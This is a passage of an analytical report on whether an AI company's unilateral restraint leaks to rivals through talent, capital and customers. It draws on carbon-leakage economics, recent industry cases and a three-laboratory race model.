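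Until the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. The charge applies to goods imported since 1 January 2026, but certificates for them do not go on sale until February 2027, so it is too early to measure any effect on leakage. Frontier Economics (2026) reported that, ahead of a review due in the second half of 2026, the chemical industry and several member states had suggested weakening the path of the underlying carbon price, extending free permits or even abandoning the trading system.

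In the models that Branger and Quirion pooled, border adjustments lowered the leakage rate by 6 percentage points. They cannot eliminate leakage, because a tariff on steel does not stop other countries from burning more coal when its price falls. ICAP notes that researchers often find this fuel channel to be the most persistent source of leakage, and that governments have no immediate tools to address it.

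### Clean research against carbon taxes

A carbon tax restrains a harmful activity, while a subsidy for clean research speeds up a technology that can replace it. Economists have compared what one region acting alone can achieve with each policy, so their models are the closest counterpart in climate economics to the unilateral feasibility asymmetry.

The models rest on directed technical change, the idea that researchers work on whatever pays best. Suppose a clean and a dirty technology can substitute for each other. In the version by Hemous (2013), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technical Change in a Global Economy*, their revenues without any policy follow the rule

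clean revenue ÷ dirty revenue = (A꜀ ÷ A_d)^(ε − 1)

where A꜀ and A_d are the productivities of the clean and the dirty technology, and ε measures how easily buyers switch between them. Hemous's main simulation sets ε at 5. If the clean technology is half as productive as the dirty one, it earns (1/2)⁴, or one-sixteenth, as much. Most researchers therefore improve the dirty technology, and the gap widens. But if a subsidy lasts long enough to make the clean technology twice as productive, it earns 16 times as much, and researchers will keep improving it after the subsidy ends.

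Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, suggested that action by one region might be enough to prevent a global environmental disaster. Acemoglu, Aghion and Hemous (2013), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change in a North-South Model*, worked out when it would be. In their model, the North invents technologies and the South copies them. The North taxes carbon and subsidises clean research until its inventors switch to clean technology. If the two regions do not trade, the South eventually switches too, because clean technologies have become better to copy.

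Copying clean technology may not reduce the South's pollution, because better technology also makes the South richer, and a richer economy uses more of everything, including dirty inputs. Dirty production falls only if ε is greater than 1 ÷ (1 − α), where α is the share of machines in production. If machines account for a third, ε must exceed 1.5. The environment must also be healthy enough at the start to survive the transition.

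Trade can undo this result. Once the North turns to clean production, the South can specialise in dirty goods and sell them to the North. If the South's clean industry starts far enough behind, the South may end up producing only dirty goods, so nobody there gains by copying clean technology, however good it has become. In that case, no Northern policy that only redirects research prevents the disaster, although the same policy would have worked without trade. This outcome depends partly on Southern firms failing to coordinate, but for some parameter values the policy fails under trade even if they all switch to clean technology whenever they can. In their 2014 follow-up, *The environment and directed technical change in a North-South model*, the three economists called the conditions for unilateral success restrictive and global coordination "highly desirable".

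*The dynamic impact of unilateral environmental policies* (Hemous, 2016) separates the tax from the subsidy more sharply. Both regions now invent, and inventions at first stay in the region where they are made. Each region can make a polluting good, such as steel or chemicals, using clean or dirty methods, and a second good that never pollutes. A Northern carbon tax makes Northern steel more expensive, so steelmaking moves south. Research follows the industry, and Southern researchers improve dirty methods because those are ahead in the South. Ordinary leakage only moves production, but here the tax also advances dirty technology, so it can speed up the damage.

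A clean-research subsidy has the opposite effect on trade. It draws Northern researchers into clean steelmaking, which makes the North's steel industry cleaner and more competitive. If the North overtakes the South, steelmaking moves north and the South shifts to the good that never pollutes. The subsidy can then end, because the market keeps the arrangement in place.

Research support alone is enough if the South's initial advantage in the polluting industry is small. If the environment is healthy enough at the start, it also works when people need the two goods in fairly fixed proportions, because the South then cannot put all its researchers into steel. It can fail when the South makes only steel and its dirty methods are far ahead. Every Southern researcher then improves dirty steelmaking, and the North never catches up even if all its researchers work on clean steelmaking. In that case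 the North also needs a temporary trade tax, which shrinks the South's steel industry while the North builds its own.

The 2013 working paper includes a simulation based on the world economy of 2003–2007. In the simulation, 6°C of warming counts as a disaster, and the cost is the share of world consumption lost in every period, compared with a hypothetical world where dirty production stopped polluting.

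| Policy | Disaster | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | After 50 years | 100% |
| Northern taxes on carbon and dirty research | No later than with no policy | 100% |
| Northern carbon tax and research subsidies | Avoided | 24.75% |
| Northern carbon tax, research subsidies and trade tax | Avoided | 24.64% |
| Best policy in both regions | Avoided | 6.36% |

In the simulation, research subsidies determine whether the policy succeeds, and the trade tax adds almost nothing. But acting alone costs nearly four times as much as acting together. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the simulated industries relocate very quickly. Hemous acknowledges that several real-world features would slow relocation, such as workers and equipment that cannot easily change industries. The French manufacturers responded to a carbon price by investing in cleaner equipment, which also suggests that a modest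 tax drives away less industry than the simulation implies.

Knowledge that crosses borders makes the North's task easier. In an extension where the lagging region partly catches up each period, the South can switch to clean methods while still making most of the steel, though a carbon tax alone still fails. In practice the spread is limited, and Hemous cites a finding that inventors patented only 15 per cent of clean innovations in more than one country between 2000 and 2005. Van den Bijgaart (2015), in *The Unilateral Implementation of a Sustainable Growth Path with Directed Technical Change*, found that if countries outside the agreement drive global innovation, the participants need policies that move clean production to those countries, so that research there shifts towards clean technology too.

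### Where the comparison with AI holds and breaks

The channels have close counterparts in AI. If a laboratory holds back, its customers can buy from a rival, as steel buyers can, and investors can fund someone else. The computer chips it no longer buys are like the unburned coal. If chipmakers already sell every chip they can produce, rivals will take the spare ones and leakage through this channel will be close to 100 per cent, but it will be lower if chipmakers respond by producing fewer. A larger coalition would probably reduce leakage in AI too, because every laboratory that joins is one fewer place for customers and chips to go.

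The low leakage rates that researchers measured in Europe apply less well to AI, because they come from a mild policy and from industries that are expensive to move. An AI researcher can change employers in a few weeks, and many customers can switch to another company's model by changing a few lines of code. Data centres are as hard to move as steelworks, but their owners can rent them to another developer without moving them.

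The success of clean research may not extend to most defences either. Solar power reduces emissions because people who buy it need less coal, but a software patch or a pathogen detector doesn't reduce anyone's demand for more capable AI. The nearest counterpart to clean steel is an AI system that is safer than its rivals and at least as useful, so that customers choose it over them. In Hemous's model, the North succeeds by taking over the polluting industry and cleaning it up. Unlike a clean steelmaker, a cautious laboratory that followed this strategy could advance the frontier it wants to slow, because it would have to compete for the lead in AI.

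A more basic difference is that climate harm depends on total emissions, while the arrival of a dangerous AI capability depends on the fastest developer. With carbon, a leakage rate of 15 per cent always leaves 85 per cent of the benefit. Suppose that laboratories A, B and C each need 100 more units of research to reach a dangerous capability. A does 100 units a year and would get there in 12 months, B does 50 and would need 24 months, and C does 10. A then stops, and 15 of its 100 units move to a rival. If they go to B, B does 65 units a year and arrives after about 18.5 months, so A's restraint gains 6.5 months instead of 12, and leakage of 15 per cent has removed nearly half the delay. If they go to C, C still needs four years, B arrives first in month 24, and the full 12-month delay remains. The leakage rate is the same in both cases, so a forecast for AI has to estimate who receives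 the displaced researchers and chips as well as how many move.

Ideas also spread more easily than factories. A few people who leave the cautious laboratory can bring a rival methods it would have taken years to find. But AI developers that had been copying a leading laboratory would lose a source of ideas if that laboratory stopped advancing, whereas a cement works' foreign competitors gain customers and lose nothing when it closes.

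## Where talent, capital and customers go when one company holds back

When an AI company holds back, how many researchers, investors and customers leave depends partly on what it withholds. The company might refuse one customer, delay one product or end work on more capable models, but only the last leaves researchers without their usual work.

### Talent

The forum post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that a pause drives staff to rivals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) If a laboratory suddenly stops improving its models, this most affects its capabilities researchers, who make the models more powerful. They often have high status and long-standing connections in the company, so they can rally colleagues against the decision. Staff at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, showed their power in November 2023,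 after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days.

Researchers who leave a paused laboratory take inside knowledge with them. The laboratory falls behind and its rivals reach dangerous capabilities sooner, so more companies have to notice the danger and stop in time. Leaders who expect researchers to leave may also decide not to pause at all. Counting resignations would miss this effect, because nobody leaves if the pause never happens.

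The post recommends that companies prepare for a pause. They could warn staff when one looks likely within a year, keep a plan for moving people to other projects, and offer paid leave, for several years if necessary. One reply suggested giving every employee a "pause role", such as a safety project to join if capabilities work stops. Another pointed out that software companies routinely reorganise, and that people who run servers or clean data could keep doing much the same work. A more sceptical reply argued that paying researchers not to work keeps talent scarce only until newcomers learn the field, and that AI systems may eventually do the research themselves. Both problems are worse for a pause of several years than for one of a few months.

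Employees' shares may be a bigger obstacle than idleness. One reply advised companies to pay staff mainly in money that keeps its value if capabilities work stops, because a stake in future profits would lose most of its value. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026, the average stake among its 5,300 employees was worth more than $40 million, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. If a pause cut the share price by a quarter, the average loss would exceed $10 million. Holdings are very unequal, so most employees would lose less, but many would still have a strong personal reason to object. A lower price would also give employees who must stay to receive all their shares less reason to do so, just when rivals are likely to try to recruit them.

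Anthropic seems to screen for this problem. In *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* (Mills, 2026), an applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Applicants can easily give the desired answer, so the question probably filters out only the most candid ones.

Researchers can move very quickly. Lilian Weng announced on 27 July 2026 that she was leaving Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she had co-founded. Within 48 hours, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, there were reports that she had joined OpenAI to lead research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Thinking Machines had not paused, so the episode is evidence of how fast researchers can move, but not of how restraint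 affects them. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are, voids most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so the law does little to slow such moves. Companies can still sue over stolen trade secrets, but these suits protect documents better than they protect what a researcher remembers.

Restraint can also attract staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice once candidates told them so. Anthropic has attracted people from competitors, and Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*, lists co-founders of OpenAI and xAI and the head of Microsoft's AI platform among its hires that year.

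It is hard to know how many people joined Anthropic because of its caution. The company was growing fast and about to list its shares, and according to a source Mills cites, Amodei questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Better evidence would come from people who had offers from both Anthropic and a rival. If a larger share of them chose Anthropic just after it withheld something, and its pay offers had not changed, caution would be a more convincing explanation.

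Some people leave the frontier laboratories without joining a rival. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes a move to METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies much of modern AI, asked others to do something similar in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He acknowledged that company staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thought that safety work there was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicted with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. As an alternative employer, he offered LawZero, a non-profit he founded, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

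Such departures can reduce capabilities work across the industry, instead of moving it to another company, if the person had been doing that work. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data. If he does not join another developer, the industry loses a capabilities researcher. When a safety researcher leaves, capabilities work continues much as before, and the company loses someone who might have argued for restraint. Bengio's advice could therefore make a future pause less likely at the companies his readers leave, even if it strengthens protective work elsewhere.

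### Capital

AI companies have already committed much of the money they hope to earn to compute agreements, which are contracts for chips and data centres that can run for years. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite an estimate that Anthropic alone entered into agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. On 26 October the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies must submit before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at about $800 billion and the money on hand at $131 billion. The share sale raised another $81 billion, bringing the total to $212 billion, or about a quarter of the commitments. Anthropic therefore has to pay for most of them from future revenue or further fundraising.

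Those bills would continue during a pause. A laboratory that stopped training models could keep its chips from rivals by using them to serve customers or do safety research. If it ran short of money, it might have to rent them to another developer. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has already sold a large part of its computing capacity to Anthropic. How many of a laboratory's existing chips would go to rivals therefore depends partly on its finances, and a company with large reserves could pause for longer without supplying them.

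Shareholders can sell within seconds, but the buyer pays them, and the company keeps the money it raised. A lower share price still makes the next round of fundraising more expensive and reduces the value of employees' pay. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that investors are betting on speed and will not let the companies slow down. That seems too strong for Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, its founders largely control it through a special class of shares, so the founders could choose a pause and accept the losses.

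Anthropic has told investors that it does not intend to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads its S-1 as saying that pacing must happen across the industry, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company also warns in the filing that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have a legal incentive to disclose every serious risk they can think of, so the warning reveals little about what Anthropic would give up to avoid those risks.

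Investors bought the shares anyway, and on 30 November the price closed about 26 per cent above its initial level. Amodei had publicly called for slower development in September, so talk of pacing evidently did not deter them. Perhaps they believed that Anthropic would not slow down unless its rivals did. An actual pause would be a much harder test of their support. OpenAI was planning its own listing at the time, so disappointed investors would soon have had an obvious alternative. However, extra money only speeds up a rival that can find more chips or researchers to spend it on.

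### Customers

Many software developers can switch models easily, but a bank or hospital usually takes longer because it has to review the new supplier's security, renegotiate contracts and check that its systems still work. Customers also have less reason to switch if the rival's model is clearly worse.

When a company refuses one use of its model, the customers who wanted that use may leave, but everyone else keeps the same product. When it delays a new model, customers keep the old one and compare it with whatever rivals release. A company can therefore survive a well-publicised refusal and still lose customers steadily during a long pause. Amodei's claim that responsible practices attract some customers is more plausible for refusals, since they don't make the product worse for the remaining customers.

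A company's sales are also a poor measure of leakage. Suppose a company earns $100 million a month and refuses terms demanded by a customer worth $5 million of that. The customer buys the same service from a rival, while public approval brings the company $8 million of new monthly business. The company's revenue rises to $103 million, but the use it objected to continues in full. Conversely, a company could lose half its customers by withholding a dangerous product that nobody else can make, and its restraint would still have worked.

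### Two chatbots that companies held back

In January 2020 Google described a chatbot called Meena but declined to offer even a public demonstration because of unsolved problems with safety and bias. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on Google's chatbots and wanted the company to release one, left in 2021 and founded Character.AI. The start-up opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023.

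Researchers had a substitute after three months. In April 2020 Facebook let anyone download BlenderBot, a chatbot that its evaluators found more engaging than Meena. A chatbot with very large numbers of users took almost three years to appear. Google's caution may have contributed to that delay, since few other companies could have put a good chatbot in front of so many people in 2020.

Shazeer's departure is a clear example of talent displacement, since he left in large part because Google's caution frustrated him. But it was ChatGPT that ended the delay, and OpenAI built it without him, although it relied on the transformer, a neural network design that he and others at Google had published in 2017. Google had therefore already published the central idea and was withholding only a product. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and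 brought Shazeer back, but 新智元 reported that he left again in the summer of 2026.

Anthropic held back a chatbot for a shorter time. It wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT appeared six to eight months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. There is little sign of displacement, since OpenAI already had its own model and did not need Anthropic's staff, investors or customers to launch it. The main limit on Anthropic's restraint was coverage shortfall, because OpenAI had never agreed to wait.

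The decision may still have delayed the commercial race by some months. Google opened access to Bard less than four months after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that the first popular chatbot pushed others to hurry. If Claude had come out in the summer of 2022 and become as popular, the rush might have started then. But ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI, and a chatbot from a little-known start-up might have attracted much less attention.

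Anthropic's restraint also did not reassure its competitors. The *New York Times* reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried ChatGPT out partly because they worried that rivals would release chatbots first. A company that holds back quietly can therefore still give others a reason to rush. Amodei now writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. It evidently recovered, since the share sale made it the world's most valuable AI company.

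### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February the government told its agencies to stop using Claude and moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide its models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

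That is the fastest substitution of the five cases, though replacing a system takes longer than signing a contract, and the government allowed up to six months to phase Claude out of military work. OpenAI said its own agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If those terms restrict the Pentagon as much as Anthropic's would have, Anthropic lost a customer but the limits survived. If they allow any lawful use, the Pentagon got what it wanted from a different supplier. The public descriptions of the agreement don't make clear which is closer to the truth. In either case, the refusal made the limits a public issue, which a quiet concession would not have done.

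Anthropic lost government contracts, but its Claude app rose to first place in the American app store around the same time. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, an essay otherwise critical of Amodei, noted that by September the company had made a profit in two consecutive quarters. Mowshowitz found positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year.

Those figures rule out a commercial disaster, but they cannot show that the refusal helped. App store rankings reflect recent downloads, which may bring in little money, and demand for AI was growing so fast that Anthropic would probably have grown anyway. Mills thought it was unclear whether the company's choices had reduced its revenue overall. Business customers that also supply the military had a particular reason to be wary. Anthropic listed the dispute among the risks in its S-1, eight months after the break.

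### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations, many of which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. The model could also attack cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. In July the company reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that researchers using the model had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use.

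A rival, OpenAI, caught up within five months. On 1 September it said that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level on its scale of cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI may have had the ability earlier, since it announced the result only when preparing to release the model. The two companies also measure cyber ability differently, so the announcement cannot show exactly when Astra matched Mythos Preview.

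OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but to limit its strongest cyber functions to trusted testers at first. It could have courted the customers Anthropic was turning away, but chose not to, at least initially. It may have been following Anthropic's example, or it may have seen the same danger and been just as careful without that example.

Such limits are useful only until attackers can get similar ability elsewhere. The main concern is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's restrictions. In late August OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. If "months" meant three to six, defenders would have had roughly eight to eleven months between Anthropic's announcement and widespread attacks.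 Some of the signatories sell security products, so they had a reason to stress urgency, but they also had unusually good information about what the models could do.

A window of that length can be valuable. If a hospital needs five months to replace vulnerable software, an eight-month restriction gives it enough time, but a three-month one does not. Anthropic could decide alone who used Mythos Preview, but not how quickly others repaired their systems.

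### The reported request to pause cryptography research

Later in 2026 the laboratories' models found weaknesses in cryptography that people already use. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the US government of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and that the administration had asked them to pause this work. It was unclear whether all of them did. On 8 December Maura Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American systems, disputed reports that it had requested a pause.

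In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

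The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, had objected the day before to slowing the research itself. She accepted that researchers should be careful about disclosing a flaw in a system people use, particularly while defenders need time to respond. But she argued that cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument is common among cryptographers.

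The separate discoveries support her view. If only Anthropic had stopped, OpenAI would still have found weaknesses, even if nobody had changed jobs. It is less certain that a developer outside the United States would have found them as soon. VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the laboratories' work, which is different from discovering the weaknesses independently. If China would need two more years to find a weakness itself but could steal the method next month, a pause that prevented the American discovery might gain almost two years. If China would find the weakness next month anyway, a pause would mainly leave defenders uninformed.

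Keeping methods secret avoids some of this trade-off. The government could warn people without telling attackers how to proceed, and on 2 December the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography for national security systems. But secrecy prevents outside cryptographers from checking the results or working out which systems are most exposed, and a single theft from the laboratories would end it.

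If the request happened, the government approached several laboratories at once rather than asking one company to hold back alone. None of them had to worry that the others it approached were free to continue. That removes much of the competitive disadvantage among American companies, but a foreign developer could still make the same discovery.

### How much displacement the cases show

Two of the cases involve displacement in the strict sense. Shazeer left Google and built what the company would not release, and the Pentagon took its business to OpenAI. In the others, rivals mostly supplied the withheld capability through work they were already doing. This difference matters when designing a pause, because better pay or paid leave might have kept Shazeer at Google but would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT.

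The intervals range from hours to almost three years, but they don't measure displacement. Suppose a company withholds a product in January and a rival launches a similar one in September. The same dates could have different explanations. If the rival would have launched in September anyway, the restraint displaced nothing. If the rival had planned to launch in December but hired the first company's frustrated engineers, displacement brought the launch forward by three months. If competition from the withheld product would have pushed the rival to launch in June, the restraint delayed the launch by three months.

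AI has no comparison group like the unregulated French manufacturers, because there are only a few frontier developers and each reacts to the others. Rivals' launch plans from before the restraint, records of job offers to the company's staff, and the reasons people gave for leaving would help researchers estimate the restraint's effect, but companies rarely publish any of these.

The restraint in these cases was also mild. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI limited a product, a customer or a set of findings while they kept building more capable models. It is unclear whether any laboratory paused its cryptography research. A company that refuses a contract can put the same researchers to work on its next model, and its shares may rise. A long pause in capabilities work would take away the researchers' projects and much of the investors' reason for paying so much for the shares, so more people would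 probably leave than in any of these cases.

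## What one laboratory's restraint achieves when rivals can respond

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three laboratories with and without restraint by one of them. The laboratories compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe.

### Three laboratories and one prize

The race begins when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory gives 5 per cent of its computing power to safety research and divides the rest between customers and research that makes its models more capable. Its only decision is the share of its total computing power that goes to capability research, which is fixed at the start. At a share of 50 per cent, the race takes 18 months. Halving the share lengthens the race to only about 22 months, because computing power doubles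 every six months and a slower laboratory has more of it by the time it reaches each stage.

Each laboratory might cause a catastrophe along the way, which Gan mainly takes to mean that people lose control of AI. Half the danger at full speed comes from having a capable model in use and half from training a stronger one that nobody understands yet. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. Adding up the monthly risks gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is

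P = 1 − e^(−H)

If all three laboratories put 50 per cent of their computing power into capability research, H is ln 4, or about 1.39, and P is 75 per cent. Each laboratory contributes a third of the hazard, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three.

If there is no catastrophe, each laboratory keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3B. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize but does not guarantee it. A laboratory that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with one-third if all three are level.

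Suppose that one laboratory considers taking a month longer. It would lose 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff because the money comes later, and 2.5 per cent because its chances of the prize get worse. Let V be the amount by which cumulative hazard would fall if all three laboratories took a month longer. If only one does, hazard falls by V/3. The delay is therefore worth it to that laboratory only if V/3 is at least 2.75 per cent, so V must be at least 8.25 per cent. Gan's general rule is that a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay if

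V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain between them. Gan's values are N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5.

Under a common rule the laboratories slow down together, so no laboratory's chance of winning the prize changes and V counts in full. They should then accept any month of delay for which V is at least r, or 0.25 per cent, a threshold 33 times lower. Each laboratory puts only 0.06 per cent of its computing power into capability research, the race takes 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 per cent. If the rule may delay the finish by at most 12 months, the probability falls only to 47 per cent at best. Gan's common rule maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, which excludes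 both what customers gain from better AI and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe.

The prize and the shared hazard reinforce each other. If the prize did not depend on speed, the three laboratories would choose a research share of 0.33 per cent, and the risk would be 12 per cent. If each laboratory counted all the hazard from its own research but still competed for the prize, the share would be 3.1 per cent and the risk 33 per cent. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace without any rule. But one laboratory cannot achieve this by publishing alone, and the model leaves out foreign developers, who would also read the findings.

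### When one laboratory slows down

Gan then lets one laboratory commit to a lower research share while its two rivals choose whatever suits them best.

| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one laboratory slows | Risk if all three do | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

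If one laboratory adopts the coordinated share of 0.06 per cent, its rivals slow from 50 to 35 per cent and the risk falls by 18 percentage points. That is 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule achieves, but it would still be a very large benefit for one company to provide.

The laboratory loses much less from milder restraint. By Gan's formulas, a laboratory with a 10 per cent research share finishes in about month 28, and its chance of the prize falls from a third to roughly a fifth. It loses at most a few per cent of its expected payoff, because it also becomes more likely to survive. With a 0.06 per cent share, it finishes in month 69, has about a 1 per cent chance of the prize and loses around a fifth of its expected payoff. These figures don't include the effect of customers, staff and investors who might leave in the meantime.

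Gan does not calculate a leakage rate, but the published figures are enough to work one out. A risk of 6 per cent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.06. If one laboratory slowed to the coordinated share and its rivals carried on as before, the industry's hazard would be the average of the three:

(0.06 + 2 ln 4) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.94

This gives a risk of about 61 per cent. Because the rivals also slow down, the risk is 57 per cent and the hazard is about 0.84. The restrained laboratory cut the industry's hazard by 0.44, and its rivals cut it by about another 0.1. The leakage rate measured in hazard is therefore between −0.2 and −0.25, depending on rounding. Measured in research shares, it would be about −0.6, because the rivals together give up 30 percentage points in response to a cut of 50. Hazard is the better measure because cutting a laboratory's research share by a third does not make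 it a third less dangerous.

Almost all the remaining risk is coverage shortfall. The two rivals respond by becoming more careful, but their contribution to the industry's hazard falls only from 0.92 to about 0.82. In this model, one laboratory's restraint achieves little compared with a common rule because the other two never joined.

When the risk is this high, each laboratory that slows down also reduces it by more than the one before. If the others' speeds stayed fixed, slowing one laboratory to the coordinated share would reduce the risk by about 14 percentage points, slowing a second by another 22, and slowing the last by another 34. Each slowdown removes the same amount of hazard, but it is more likely to prevent a catastrophe when the other laboratories are less likely to cause one anyway. A laboratory that thinks its own restraint would achieve almost nothing may therefore be right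 only because no other laboratory has slowed down yet.

At a research share of 35 per cent, the restrained laboratory takes an extra 51 months, but its rivals finish in about month 20 instead of month 18, so the most advanced AI arrives only two months later. The risk still falls considerably because Gan assumes that each laboratory is a separate source of danger. If most of the danger came from whichever laboratory finished first, one laboratory's restraint would achieve much less.

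### When rivals would speed up instead

Gan's rivals slow down for selfish reasons. When one laboratory drops out of contention, each rival's chance of winning the prize rises from a third to about a half. Each rival then has more reason to hurry, because a month's head start changes its chances slightly more than before, but it also has more to lose in a catastrophe. With a prize of 3B, the second effect is stronger. The gain in expected prize money from arriving a month earlier falls from 2.5 to about 2.3 per cent of a rival's expected payoff.

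A smaller prize can reverse the result. If the prize were worth only half of B and κ stayed the same, the gain from arriving a month earlier would rise from 0.71 to 0.75 per cent when one laboratory dropped out, and the rivals would speed up. Gan shows that, for small cuts starting from equal speeds with N laboratories, rivals slow down if the prize exceeds N(N − 2) times B and speed up if it is smaller. With three laboratories the threshold is 3B, which is the prize Gan assumes, so rivals would not respond to a very small cut by one laboratory. With four laboratories, the prize would have to exceed 8B for rivals to slow down. Nobody knows how much more the winner of the AI race will earn than the others, so we cannot tell from the model whether leakage is positive or negative.

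The model also leaves out displacement of the kind that took Shazeer from Google to Character.AI. Each laboratory has its own computing power, and no staff, money or customers move when one slows down. Even if a restrained laboratory rented its chips to rivals, the rivals would not speed up, because they already have chips they choose not to use for capability research. A real laboratory that is short of chips would probably use the rented ones. Any such displacement would push the leakage rate up from −0.2, perhaps above zero.

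The laboratories also cannot change their minds during the race. If they could watch each other and adjust, restraint might spread further. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that a firm can pause alone and benefit from its rival's wish to avoid disaster.

In Gan's model, the racing risk also rises with the number of laboratories. If the total hazard at any given speed stayed the same, the risk would be 53 per cent with two laboratories instead of three, and 81 per cent with four. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which adding firms shifts resources from safety to speed within a fixed pool. They also find that ways for firms to bind themselves, or the entry of a cautious public developer, can help in some circumstances.

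### Where the numbers come from

Gan's figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The group offered the numbers "for the sake of example" and called itself "highly uncertain" about how fast AI would advance and how hard alignment would be. In the same example, regulation reduces the risk to about 40 per cent, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would do the same. Gan acknowledges in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), that nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes.

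Gan also chose the value of κ that makes racing laboratories settle on a research share of 50 per cent, so the model is no evidence that real laboratories race that hard. If the prize depended half as strongly on arriving early, the model's laboratories would choose 8 per cent and the risk would be 49 per cent. If it depended twice as strongly, they would choose 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and the risk would be 81 per cent.

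The value of delay depends on how productive safety research is. If the research achieved nothing, a slower race would only expose people to dangerous models for longer, and even a common rule would not slow the laboratories down. If it were a quarter less productive than Gan assumes, the laboratories would race at the maximum speed and the risk would be 89 per cent.

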